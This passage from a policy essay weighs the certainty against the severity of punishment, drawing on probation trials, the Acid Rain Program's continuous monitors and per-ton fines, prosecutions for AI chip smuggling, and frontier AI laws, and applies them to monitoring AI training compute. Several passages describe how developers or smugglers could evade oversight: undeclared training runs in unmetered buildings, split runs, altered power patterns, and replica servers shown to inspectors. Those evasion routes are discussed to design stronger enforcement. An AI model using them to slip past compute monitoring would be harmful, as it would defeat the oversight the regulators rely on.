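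A separate trial in Delaware was more discouraging. *Decide Your Time* (O'Connell, Brent and Visher, 2016) studied 400 high-risk probationers who used drugs, half of them in a programme based on similar principles. Participants took random weekly drug tests. A first failure led to four days in a detention centre for probation violators, Saturday treatment sessions and more frequent tests. Further failures brought a curfew, then five more days in detention, and eventually a hearing before a judge. After 18 months, CrimeSolutions reports, the programme had made no significant difference to arrests, drug use or successful completion of probation.

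### Why Honolulu was different

Some people attributed Honolulu's success to Alm's personal authority. The first trial is evidence against this, because several judges took part and Hawken and Kleiman found very similar results for each. After the four-site results came out, Alm said that HOPE had always depended on skilled, supportive supervision, with the sanctions as a backup. Honolulu's probation officers all had master's degrees in social work and training in counselling methods. But officers with the same training also supervised the control group, so the training alone cannot explain why the HOPE group did better. Short jail stays may work only when combined with good supervision, but neither trial tested this.

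HOPE may also have had less room to improve on ordinary probation on the mainland. Ordinary probation in Honolulu rarely punished early violations, whereas at one of the four mainland sites probation officers could already impose short jail stays themselves. Lattimore and colleagues recorded what happened after each violation, which allows a rough check of this explanation. In Oregon, jail was the next recorded event after 75 per cent of violations under HOPE and 46 per cent under ordinary probation. In Arkansas the figures were 63 and 13 per cent, a contrast nearly as sharp as Honolulu's. If strict ordinary probation hid HOPE's benefits elsewhere, those benefits should have been obvious in Arkansas. HOPE participants there had fewer arrests, but more convictions and faster revocations. Arkansas is an imperfect test, since only 24 per cent of its HOPE participants were at moderate or high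 risk of reoffending.

The penalty for persistent violators differed too. In at least two of the four sites, revocation could lead to only about 90 days in prison, whereas Honolulu's judges could impose years. Lattimore and colleagues note that this gave people less reason to comply. If they are right, HOPE's original success, usually credited to certainty, depended partly on severity, but nobody has tested this directly.

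Another possibility is that many participants could not, or would not, respond to the threat. Most of those the researchers interviewed in depth said they thought little about punishment before breaking a rule, and some did not care about a few days in jail. Delaware's programme accepted only people who had failed an initial drug test. Yet about two-thirds of participants in Honolulu's pilot programme used methamphetamine, and those with the most serious addictions did as well as the rest. Addiction does not make deterrence impossible, but it may make the result depend more on treatment and supervision.

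The simplest explanation is that the first result was unusually good and did not generalise. It came from a single city and one year of follow-up. The two later trials together had almost four times as many participants, in five places, and neither found an overall reduction in arrests. Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews policy trials, suggests that the many jurisdictions that copied HOPE because of its large early effects might have acted prematurely. By January 2015, 28 states had HOPE or something similar.

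### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the doctrine deny that it failed. A post from New York University's Marron Institute argues that the four-site trial tested one rigid programme, whereas "swift, certain and fair" is a principle that each place must adapt. The counties could not revise the programme when problems arose, and some jailed people for not paying probation fees. The evaluation also included the first participants, who joined before the threat of jail had become credible.

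Another objection in the post is that the jail terms were too long, averaging more than ten days per violation, when Hawaii now uses two days for most violations. The median stay in the trial was four days, but dividing the total days by the number of stays gives an average of about 12, so some stays were much longer. Still, the trial's jail terms were not obviously harsher than those in the original programme. Lattimore and colleagues give Hawaii's average as 19 days, and most jail sanctions in each county were no longer than that.

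Results in Texas support the argument about implementation. Texas followed the HOPE model most closely, and its participants had fewer arrests than the control group and kept their probation for longer. They also cost about $5,600 more each over two years. Defenders also point to Washington State, where a statewide programme of swift and certain sanctions reduced time in prison. But researchers there compared periods before and after the change, without random assignment, and the state legalised marijuana in the meantime. Kleiman (2016), in *Swift–Certain–Fair*, accepted that the Delaware programme had largely failed.

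The defenders are right that one failed design does not refute the general principle. But the four counties had federal money, expert advisers and full-time coordinators, which most places adopting such a programme would lack. If the principle works only after careful local adaptation, near-certain punishment is not enough by itself.

### Twice-daily tests in South Dakota

South Dakota's 24/7 Sobriety programme applies the doctrine more narrowly, to drinking by people who have committed drink-driving offences. It requires them to take a breath test twice a day and immediately jails those who fail, typically for one day. Hahn (2025), in *Swift and Certain Punishment*, says evaluations of both this programme and HOPE show that the vast majority of participants reduce the behaviour the tests target. Reducing drinking during testing is easier than achieving a lasting fall in crime, which HOPE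 failed to do in the four counties.

Drinkers on 24/7 Sobriety are far less likely to escape detection than drug users on HOPE, because they never go much more than half a day without a test, whereas someone on HOPE could go several days. 24/7 Sobriety also concentrates on one rule, with one simple test and one known penalty, so officers have little reason to make exceptions. A power meter that runs continuously in a declared data centre would resemble the breath tests more than HOPE's hotline.

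Hahn defends both programmes as triage, in which most people stop when punishment is predictable and those who continue show that they need treatment or confinement. In HOPE's pilot, 52 per cent of participants never failed or missed a test in their first year, while 22 per cent failed or missed at least three. Mild penalties can therefore let an authority reserve its more expensive measures for a minority, provided it has such measures.

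The effects may also end when the testing ends. Hawken and colleagues describe a 2013 trial in which parolees received HOPE-style tests and sanctions for six months. The early results resembled Honolulu's, but by 18 months the difference from ordinary supervision had disappeared.

### Addicted people and organisations that plan

Hawken and Kleiman argue for swift, mild punishment on the grounds that crime attracts reckless and impulsive people, who discount a distant and unlikely prison term but respond to a few days in jail tomorrow. An organisation that trains a frontier AI model plans for months and can calculate its risks, so it should respond more reliably than an addicted person to a penalty that exceeds the gain from a violation, even if the penalty arrives late. HOPE's disappointing results among people who gave punishment little thought are therefore weak evidence that making punishment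 certain would fail to deter such an organisation.

An organisation is also better than a probationer at exploiting gaps in monitoring. Honolulu's probation officers worried that the lack of weekend tests gave participants a safe time to use drugs. Before starting an undeclared training run, a developer would look for a similar gap, perhaps a building without a meter. The developer also has far more to gain than a probationer who uses drugs, so its penalty would have to be much larger.

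HOPE's effects were clearest on the behaviour that officers checked, such as drug use and missed appointments, and much weaker on other crime. Checks on declared data centres might likewise prevent hidden training there without affecting what a developer does elsewhere. An AI regime would also need a way to deal with developers that pay each small penalty and keep breaking the rules. Honolulu could send persistent violators to prison for years, but a regime that relied only on mild sanctions would have no comparable penalty.

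## The US Acid Rain Program: continuous monitoring and fixed penalties

Like HOPE, the Acid Rain Program combines frequent checks with a penalty announced in advance, but it applies them to companies. It limits sulphur dioxide emissions from American power stations that burn coal and other fossil fuels. Congress created it in 1990, and its limits took effect in 1995. Instruments in the smokestacks measure the pollution around the clock, and a company that exceeds its limit pays a fixed fine for every excess ton. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, has repeatedly reported compliance at or near 100 per cent.

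### From the smokestack to the fine

The programme is a cap-and-trade system, in which the government sets a limit on total pollution and issues permits up to that limit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits Regulation* (1993), each permit allows one ton of sulphur dioxide. EPA allocates permits to power stations every year, and the owners can use, sell or save them. A station that can cut its pollution cheaply may therefore sell spare permits to one that can't. Since 2010 the cap has been 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the industry emitted in 1980.

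Coal-burning units must have continuous monitors. One instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the smokestack and another measures the flow of gas. Together, the two readings give the tons released each hour. Units that burn oil or gas may estimate their emissions from the fuel they use. EPA's *Acid Rain and Related Programs* (2010) reports that 31 per cent of units had continuous monitors in 2009, but these units produced more than 99 per cent of the sulphur dioxide.

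An operator might let a monitor fail to hide a week of high emissions. To prevent this, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* require a substitute figure for any hour in which a unit burns fuel without a valid reading. *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, by Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), all EPA staff, explains that the substitute figures assume higher emissions as the share of valid hours falls below thresholds such as 95 and 90 per cent. If a monitor is neglected, the unit's recorded emissions will therefore probably exceed its actual emissions, and its owner will need extra permits. EPA doesn't have to prove why the monitor failed. An AI regime could copy this rule by counting every hour without a meter reading as an hour of training.

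Operators send EPA their hourly data every quarter. After the year ends, they have until 1 March to obtain any permits they still need, and EPA then withdraws one permit for each ton emitted.

A company without enough permits owes a fine for each excess ton. The U.S. Code's *Excess emissions penalty* sets the fine at $2,000 in 1990 dollars, and EPA (2025) gives the inflation-adjusted amount as $5,053 for 2025 and $5,200 for 2026. The company must pay even if EPA doesn't demand payment. In practice EPA sends a letter, payment is due within 30 days, and the agency rarely has to go to court. EPA also deducts one permit per excess ton from the company's allocation for a later year.

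EPA can collect those permits even more easily than the fine, because they are entries in its own register. According to EPA's 2026 calendar, the deadline for recording the permits for 2056 was 1 July, so a power station normally has decades of future permits in the register that the agency can take.

### Checking the monitors

The power companies own and maintain the monitors, so the certainty of punishment depends on whether EPA can trust the readings. Once or twice a year, testers compare each monitor with a separate measurement of the same gas. The two should normally agree to within 10 per cent, and a monitor that comes within 7.5 per cent needs only one test a year. According to Schakenbach and colleagues, the average difference was 2.5 per cent or less. If a monitor reads consistently low, the company must scale its reported emissions up, but it can't scale them down if the monitor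 reads high.

EPA's software also checks a plant's figures against one another. If the heat from the fuel it reports burning doesn't match the electricity it generated, for instance, EPA may put the plant on a list for inspection. EPA doesn't give companies this software, so they can't test their reports against it first. Inspectors visit some plants on the list and others at random, and some inspectors bring their own measuring equipment.

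The weakest part of the system is probably that companies use their own staff or hire private firms to test the monitors. Companies must tell EPA and the state when a test is scheduled so that officials can watch. A company representative also certifies the data under threat of a fine or prison. Surprise inspections are of limited use because the plant may be shut down when the inspectors arrive.

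The compliance figures are circular because a company that successfully tampered with its monitor would count as compliant. EPA had only nine enforcement cases about monitoring in roughly the first ten years, which could mean that few companies cheated or that few got caught. Measurements of sulphate in the environment provide better evidence. EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report* (2022) shows that airborne sulphate in the eastern United States fell by 76 to 79 per cent between 2000–2002 and 2019–2021. Sulphate in rain and snow fell by 71 per cent. Other rules and changes in the power industry contributed, but such a fall would be hard to explain if companies had been hiding emissions on a large scale. These measurements can't rule out cheating at a single plant, and for AI all of the danger might come from a single hidden training run.

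In 1993 few power stations used flow monitors, and EPA's field tests suggested that the monitors could meet a 15 per cent accuracy standard but not yet the 10 per cent that the agency wanted. EPA therefore required 15 per cent until the end of 1999 and 10 per cent from 2000. Many commenters on the proposal thought the stricter standard was impossible, but in 2000 the average error was 3.3 per cent. Monitoring devices for AI may improve in the same way if a regime announces its standards early, although they would also have to withstand operators' attempts to defeat them.

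### The fine compared with the gain

Sigman (2012), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Climate Policy*, cites a count of 21 fines for excess emissions in the programme's first ten years. In 2004, four of the programme's 3,391 units were short of permits for 465 tons, and their owners paid about $1.4 million in fines. The missing permits would have cost them $139,500 at the highest price bid in that year's auction. All 3,572 units complied in 2009. EPA also reported full compliance for 2021, and its *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports the same for 2022.

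The gain from a violation is the price of the permit that the company didn't buy. If EPA catches the company, it loses the fine, F, and a future permit that is worth roughly the same as the missing one. The deterrence condition p × f > g then becomes

p > g / (F + g).

In 2008 the fine was $3,337 and a permit cost about $380, so any chance of punishment above about 10 per cent should have deterred a risk-neutral company. The price of a permit fell from $187 in January 2009 to $61 in December. The 2008 fine was about 18 times the January price and 55 times the December price, so by December a 2 per cent chance of punishment would have been enough to deter such a company.

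The $1.4 million fine, shared among the owners of four generating units, was small for the electricity industry but ten times what the violation saved. The fine also grows with the violation. The average coal unit emitted about 5,400 tons in 2009, so an owner who bought no permits would have risked a fine of about $18 million to save $330,000 at December prices. Unlike the capped fines in recent AI laws, charging by the ton preserves marginal deterrence, because a company that is already short of permits still has a reason to stop polluting.

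The programme shows that near-certain detection can work with fines that don't threaten a company's survival, at least where the gain from cheating is small. It doesn't test whether certainty can replace severity, because it had plenty of both. If the chance of punishment in 2008 was 95 per cent, a fine of about $20 a ton on top of the lost permit would have been enough to deter cheating, and the actual fine was more than 160 times that.

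### Was compliance simply cheap?

Perhaps companies complied because doing so cost them little. Permits were much cheaper than expected during the first decade. By 2009 companies had saved so many that 18 million were available to cover 5.7 million tons of emissions. With about three permits for every ton, a company could run short only by being careless, so full compliance in such a year provides little evidence about deterrence.

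Still, if nobody checked emissions, companies wouldn't expect to need permits, so permits would be worthless and power stations would have no reason to install equipment that removes sulphur. In 2009, 37 units installed such equipment and cut their emissions by half, mostly to prepare for a stricter programme that began the next year. Enforcement therefore probably made companies obey the cap, even if it wasn't the reason they obeyed so perfectly. It also wasn't very expensive. Sigman cites an estimate that monitoring accounted for 7 per cent of what companies spent on compliance.

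RECLAIM, a trading programme for air pollution in the Los Angeles area, began at about the same time and allows a rough comparison. McAllister (2010), in *Enforcing Cap-and-Trade*, reports that regulators modelled its enforcement rules on the Acid Rain Program, but that enforcing them was difficult and took a lot of staff time. Between 85 and 95 per cent of participants complied in the early years. Sigman cites two explanations for the lower compliance rate: penalties were less automatic, and permits cost more relative to the penalties. The comparison suggests that cheap permits helped the Acid Rain Program, but it can't separate their effect from that of certain punishment.

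The European Union's carbon market started in 2005 with a much smaller fine relative to the permit price.

| Scheme | Fine per ton | Permit price | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid Rain Program, 2004 | $2,963 | $300 | 9% |
| Acid Rain Program, 2008 | $3,337 | $380 | 10% |
| EU carbon market, 2005–2007 | €40 | €18 | 31% |
| EU carbon market, 2008–2012 | €100 | €17 | 15% |

When European allowance prices peaked at €30 in the first period, the chance of punishment had to exceed 43 per cent to deter violations. Compliance was nonetheless high. Britain reported 99.7 per cent compliance in 2005 and no detected violations in the next three years. In Germany, 174 of 1,665 installations had some kind of violation in 2005, and 20 in 2007.

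Sigman doubts that companies thought detection was so likely, especially for small violations, and suspects that they feared other consequences besides the fine. A violation might damage their standing with customers, employees and regulators, and they might worry about receiving fewer free permits in future. These consequences resemble the stigma of an arrest, and they would make the true f larger than the official fine. If Sigman is right, small official fines might also be enough in an AI regime, provided that developers depend on the goodwill of the people who learn about the violation.

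Monitoring is also cheap partly because large smokestacks stay in one place and everyone knows where they are. Irish companies in the European market spent an average of about 6 cents per ton of carbon dioxide on monitoring and verification. The average was 30 cents for 28 projects that earned credits by reducing greenhouse gases outside the regulated industries. Looking for hidden data centres may similarly cost much more than checking declared ones.

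### From people to companies

Studies of corporate crime give regulators some support for relying on inspections. However, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 106 studies of attempts to prevent corporate offences and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low. Older studies found significant effects more often, perhaps because their designs were weaker.

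In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies to compare laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Of the measures used alone, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals. They suggest that consistent inspections may work well if the regulator also cooperates with the industry or educates it.

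Schakenbach and colleagues write that most problems in the Acid Rain Program came from misunderstanding the rules. EPA staff spent much of their time answering questions, and companies often reported problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The agency also published all the emissions data. The monitors and fines may therefore deserve less credit for compliance than they usually get.

A later handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), gives less support to mild penalties. It finds that fines deter companies only in the short term and only when they are very high, and that regulatory sanctions have "wildly inconsistent" effects on companies. The chapter relies heavily on an earlier meta-analysis, so it isn't fully independent evidence. Its finding on fines would also be expected if most fines follow rare and unpredictable investigations, because a fine that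 is rarely imposed must be large to deter. A fine imposed for every excess ton might work differently, but these reviews don't settle the question.

The earlier findings about burglars and probationers apply only partly to companies, which plan ahead and have no distant prison term to discount. Companies are also harder to mislead about the risk of being caught. Sigman notes that households consistently overestimate the risk of a tax audit, but expects large polluters to know how likely detection is.

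Fining a company may also fail to deter the employee who breaks the rule. A manager who breaks a rule to meet a deadline may earn a promotion, while the shareholders pay the fine. This may help explain why Simpson and colleagues found that regulation had a modest but consistent effect on individual offenders and a mixed effect on companies. The Acid Rain Program addresses this problem by requiring a named person to sign for the data, and that person risks prison for lying. An AI regime could likewise require a senior employee to certify that the developer had declared all its training runs.

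### More monitoring, more cases, the same harm

Companies can also learn from being caught. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that chooses a detection technology and can impose sanctions only up to a limit, and a company that decides whether to do something harmful. A company that is caught and punished can stop, or it can pay to redesign the practice so that the regulator must detect it again. Depending on the costs, the company complies from the start, offends until the regulator recognises the practice, or keeps redesigning it indefinitely.

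Suppose, using invented figures, that the practice earns the company $1 million a month, each sanction costs $2 million and each redesign costs $3 million. The company profits from starting the practice if it goes undetected for more than two months. After the company is caught, a new version is profitable only if it goes undetected for more than five months, because its earnings have to cover both the redesign and the next sanction.

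| Time to catch each version | What the company does | Cases in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Redesigns every time | 1 | 12 |
| 6 months | Redesigns every time | 2 | 12 |
| 4 months | Stops when caught | 1 | 4 |
| 1 month | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that cuts its detection time from 12 months to 6 doubles its caseload without preventing any harm. The company earns less from each version but still has a reason to continue. It gives up only when detection takes less than five months. Jin and colleagues call the intermediate result "congestion" and conclude that investment in AI monitoring reduces harm only beyond a threshold.

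The regulator has to act faster if the company can use AI as well. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from $3 million to $1 million, a new version needs to last only three months, and a regulator that takes four months can no longer stop the company. The law article *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* describes the same pattern in phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the conduct is clearly illegal but the methods keep changing.

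Power plants can't evade sulphur dioxide monitoring this way, because the monitor counts each ton however the plant produced it. Training runs are easier to redesign. A developer might split a large run into several smaller ones, or change the rhythm of its power consumption after learning what the meter had detected. A slightly better meter could then lead to more investigations and just as many hidden runs. The model is theoretical, and nobody knows where the threshold would lie for AI, but it gives good reason to doubt that each improvement in detection will increase compliance to match.

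False alarms make congestion worse when people have to review every case. In 2009, about 1,100 units in the Acid Rain Program had continuous monitors, producing roughly 27,000 hourly readings a day. If software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, EPA staff would face 270 false cases a day, and a single enforcement case about monitoring could take around 40 hours. Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, a low false-alarm rate matters as much as the ability to detect violations. EPA avoids much of this work because its missing-data rule lets it charge the operator for a doubtful hour without investigating it.

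## Smuggled AI chips: heavy penalties, uncertain detection

AI chips are easy to move between countries. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the rule, which works only if officials can confirm who is using a chip and notice when it passes through a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the export controls themselves give officials no way to do either.

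The penalties are severe. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, conspiring to break the rule carries up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A smuggling charge can bring up to 10 years. BIS can also impose civil penalties without a criminal trial. The Act set the maximum at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

Detection is much weaker. BIS posts only a handful of officers abroad to check on shipments, and in 2023 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Wire China reported in early 2026 that employees had been leaving the bureau steadily for a year. A single inspection can also be a lot of work. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that one inspection in the recent court cases involved 2,107 servers.

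### Two prosecutions

The first conviction came three years after the controls began. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China puts the number of chips at about 7,000. Hsu bought them from the computer maker Lenovo and lied about who the customers were. The first batch, worth $10.8 million, reached China with little trouble.

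In February 2025, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first part of a second order, which totaled $55.6 million. The group continued by another route. In early May, somebody told agents about chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and within days BIS sent in an undercover officer and removed the chips. The authorities arrested Hsu that month, about seven months after the first purchase. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October, and agents later arrested two other men, who pleaded not guilty. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, reports that the US attorney said the case produced the first conviction for diverting AI technology.

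A much larger case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and an outside broker arranged for a firm in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They then allegedly diverted many of these to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in spring 2025.

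*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, held up shipments and started audits. The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and found a "friendly" auditor. They allegedly filled the buyer's warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas before the company inspected it in August 2025, and allegedly reused some of these for a Commerce Department inspection in December.

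Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026, about ten months after the spring shipments. Their announcement doesn't explain what first alerted investigators. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and the court has moved his trial to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

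The Department of Justice announced another large case in October, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) describes a small case from Tampa and counts eleven people charged since November 2025, over goods and payments worth about $974 million.

### How many chips got through

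The research group Epoch AI counts smuggled chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) tallies nearly 300,000 diverted or missing by the end of 2025, based on indictments and investigative journalism. Much smuggling leaves no such trace, so Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that the true total was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

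Two other methods give smaller numbers, but each covers only part of the trade. The think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers may have been offering the same chips.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If smuggled chips explain the whole gap, and each cost about $23,000 as in Hsu's case, around 140,000 chips were smuggled by this route alone. Differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of the gap.

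### A rough estimate of certainty

The $974 million in Dennis's four cases would buy about 43,000 H100-equivalents at $23,000 each. Dividing that number by Epoch AI's estimates gives a rough chance that a smuggled chip ends up in a criminal case. The last column assumes all $2.5 billion of the Super Micro servers went to China, instead of only the $510 million that prosecutors specify.

| Chips smuggled through 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Share in a criminal case | Share if all the Super Micro servers count |
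|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 15% | 45% |
| 660,000 | 6% | 20% |
| 1.6 million | 3% | 8% |

A figure between 3 and 20 per cent seems reasonable, but it could easily be wrong. Prosecutors will probably bring more cases over shipments from these years, which would raise it. Some defendants may be acquitted, though, and the chance for each person involved is probably lower than for each chip. A group chat that organised the warehouse work in Hsu's case had 20 to 30 members, but prosecutors had charged only three people in the whole scheme by early 2026.

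The chance that somebody notices the smuggling is much higher. Epoch AI used public evidence to trace nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 45 per cent of its median estimate. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in turning suspicion into a case against someone American courts can reach.

The chance that officials intercept a chip is much lower. In Hsu's case they seized a little over $50 million in chips and cash. The median estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips would be worth about $15 billion, so this seizure equals about 0.3 per cent of the trade. BIS has surely stopped other shipments, some without announcing it, but even ten seizures of that size would total only about 3 per cent. Prosecuting one smuggler may deter the next, but prosecutions usually begin after the chips have arrived.

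### The expected penalty and the profit

Smugglers' profit margins aren't public, so any comparison of gains and penalties needs invented figures. Suppose a shell company makes a 10 per cent profit, or $16 million, on $160 million worth of chips. The maximum criminal fine for Hsu's company is twice its gross gain. If the authorities also confiscate the gain, the company loses three times what it made, and p must exceed a third to deter it. The civil maximum would be $320 million, so with confiscation a 5 per cent chance of paying it would be enough.

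The civil penalty might be just large enough to deter smuggling even at today's low certainty of punishment, but only if the smuggler can pay it. Hsu's company probably couldn't have, since the US attorney described it as having "virtually no assets or resources". Very large fines mostly threaten established companies such as Lenovo and Super Micro, which gives them a reason to check their customers. The fines hardly affect a shell company set up to deceive those companies.

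The people behind the shell company still risk prison. Suppose a broker earns a 1 per cent commission, $1.6 million, and would pay $500,000 to avoid each year in prison. Twenty years and a $1 million fine are then equivalent to a loss of $11 million. At a 6 per cent chance of punishment, the expected penalty is $660,000, well below the commission. Even if the authorities also take the commission, the chance of punishment must be about 13 per cent to deter the broker, and higher if the judge gives less than the maximum sentence.

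Congress could lengthen the sentences, but the Californian evidence suggests that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people. There is much more room to raise p. The government can also reduce g, the gain from smuggling, by allowing some sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. This removed much of the reason to smuggle the H200, but it also gave up the control on that chip.

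### Ways to raise certainty

Rewarding informants may be the cheapest option. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that the informant in Hsu's case acted "out of the goodness of their heart". Grunewald favours a bipartisan bill to encourage whistleblowers, and suggests BIS could give them a share of the penalty. Heavy fines would then help fund detection, provided the violator could pay them.

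A register of chip sales would record the owner and location of every chip, and sellers would have to report each resale. Inspectors could then pick chips at random and ask to see them. If 5 per cent of a site's chips were missing, a random sample of 50 would include at least one missing chip 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The replicas in the Super Micro case show that inspectors would also have to test whether each chip is genuine.

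Location checks could do both jobs remotely. Each chip would hold a secret digital key. A trusted server nearby would send it a random number, and the chip would sign the number with its key and return it. A replica has no valid key, so it couldn't answer. The server would also time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

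d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A reply within 2 milliseconds places the chip within 300 km. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An operator can delay a reply but can't speed it up, which means that a chip may seem farther away than it is but never nearer, as long as its key stays secret.

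A slow or missing reply is harder to interpret, because the network may be congested or the chip switched off. The regulator could copy the Acid Rain Program's missing-data rule and make owners account for every chip that doesn't reply. If a million chips were abroad and 0.1 per cent failed to reply on a given day, owners would have to account for a thousand chips.

Fast checks would also reduce the gain from smuggling. Hsu's first batch left Lenovo's distribution centre in November 2024, and the $55.6 million order followed in January. If the first chips had failed a location check in December, Lenovo could have refused the January order. But a location check can't show what a chip is doing, or stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in a Malaysian data centre. It also couldn't locate older chips that lack the feature, including those already in China with no known owner.

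### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, and they expected to release the act's final text in December.

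The requirement is loose. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, notes that the department could choose any one of them and objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random or unannounced. The Super Micro allegations support this concern, because the defendants allegedly had time to prepare replicas before the government's visit. Attestations would add even less certainty, since Hsu had already given Lenovo false assurances.

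The text Rehman quotes also covers only chips that are sent to a foreign country or change hands in one. In Hsu's case, Lenovo thought it was making a domestic sale, so it would have had no reason to add the mechanism. To close this gap, manufacturers would have to build location checks into every advanced chip, including those for American customers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. If Foster is right, the industry's real objection may be commercial, since foreign customers might avoid chips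 that report to an American server.

China's government raised this concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Ansari lists sovereignty among the main obstacles to governing AI through hardware, and friendly governments may also dislike a system that reports their chips' locations to Washington. The United States can demand tracking as a condition of sale while it has the best chips, but that becomes harder as buyers find alternatives.

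## Frontier AI laws: capped fines and self-reporting

Chip smugglers risk up to 20 years in prison, but companies that break the new laws on frontier AI (the most advanced models) risk only fines, most of them small. The authorities also depend largely on those companies to report their own failures. California, New York and Illinois have passed these laws since 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

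| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main violations | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of own safety framework | Missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents | Breach of similar duties, and of the duty to hire an auditor | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models; refusing information or access |
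| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Other ways a violation may come to light | Whistleblowers | State oversight office | Whistleblowers, annual audits | Whistleblowers; official requests for documents and tests of models |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

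The three American laws are similar. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian text, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer, which also has annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists similar violations for New York. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

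New York's legislature had wanted maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million and delayed enforcement until 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The New York Law Journal (2025) attributes the lower fines to pressure from the governor and calls the remaining stakes "modest".

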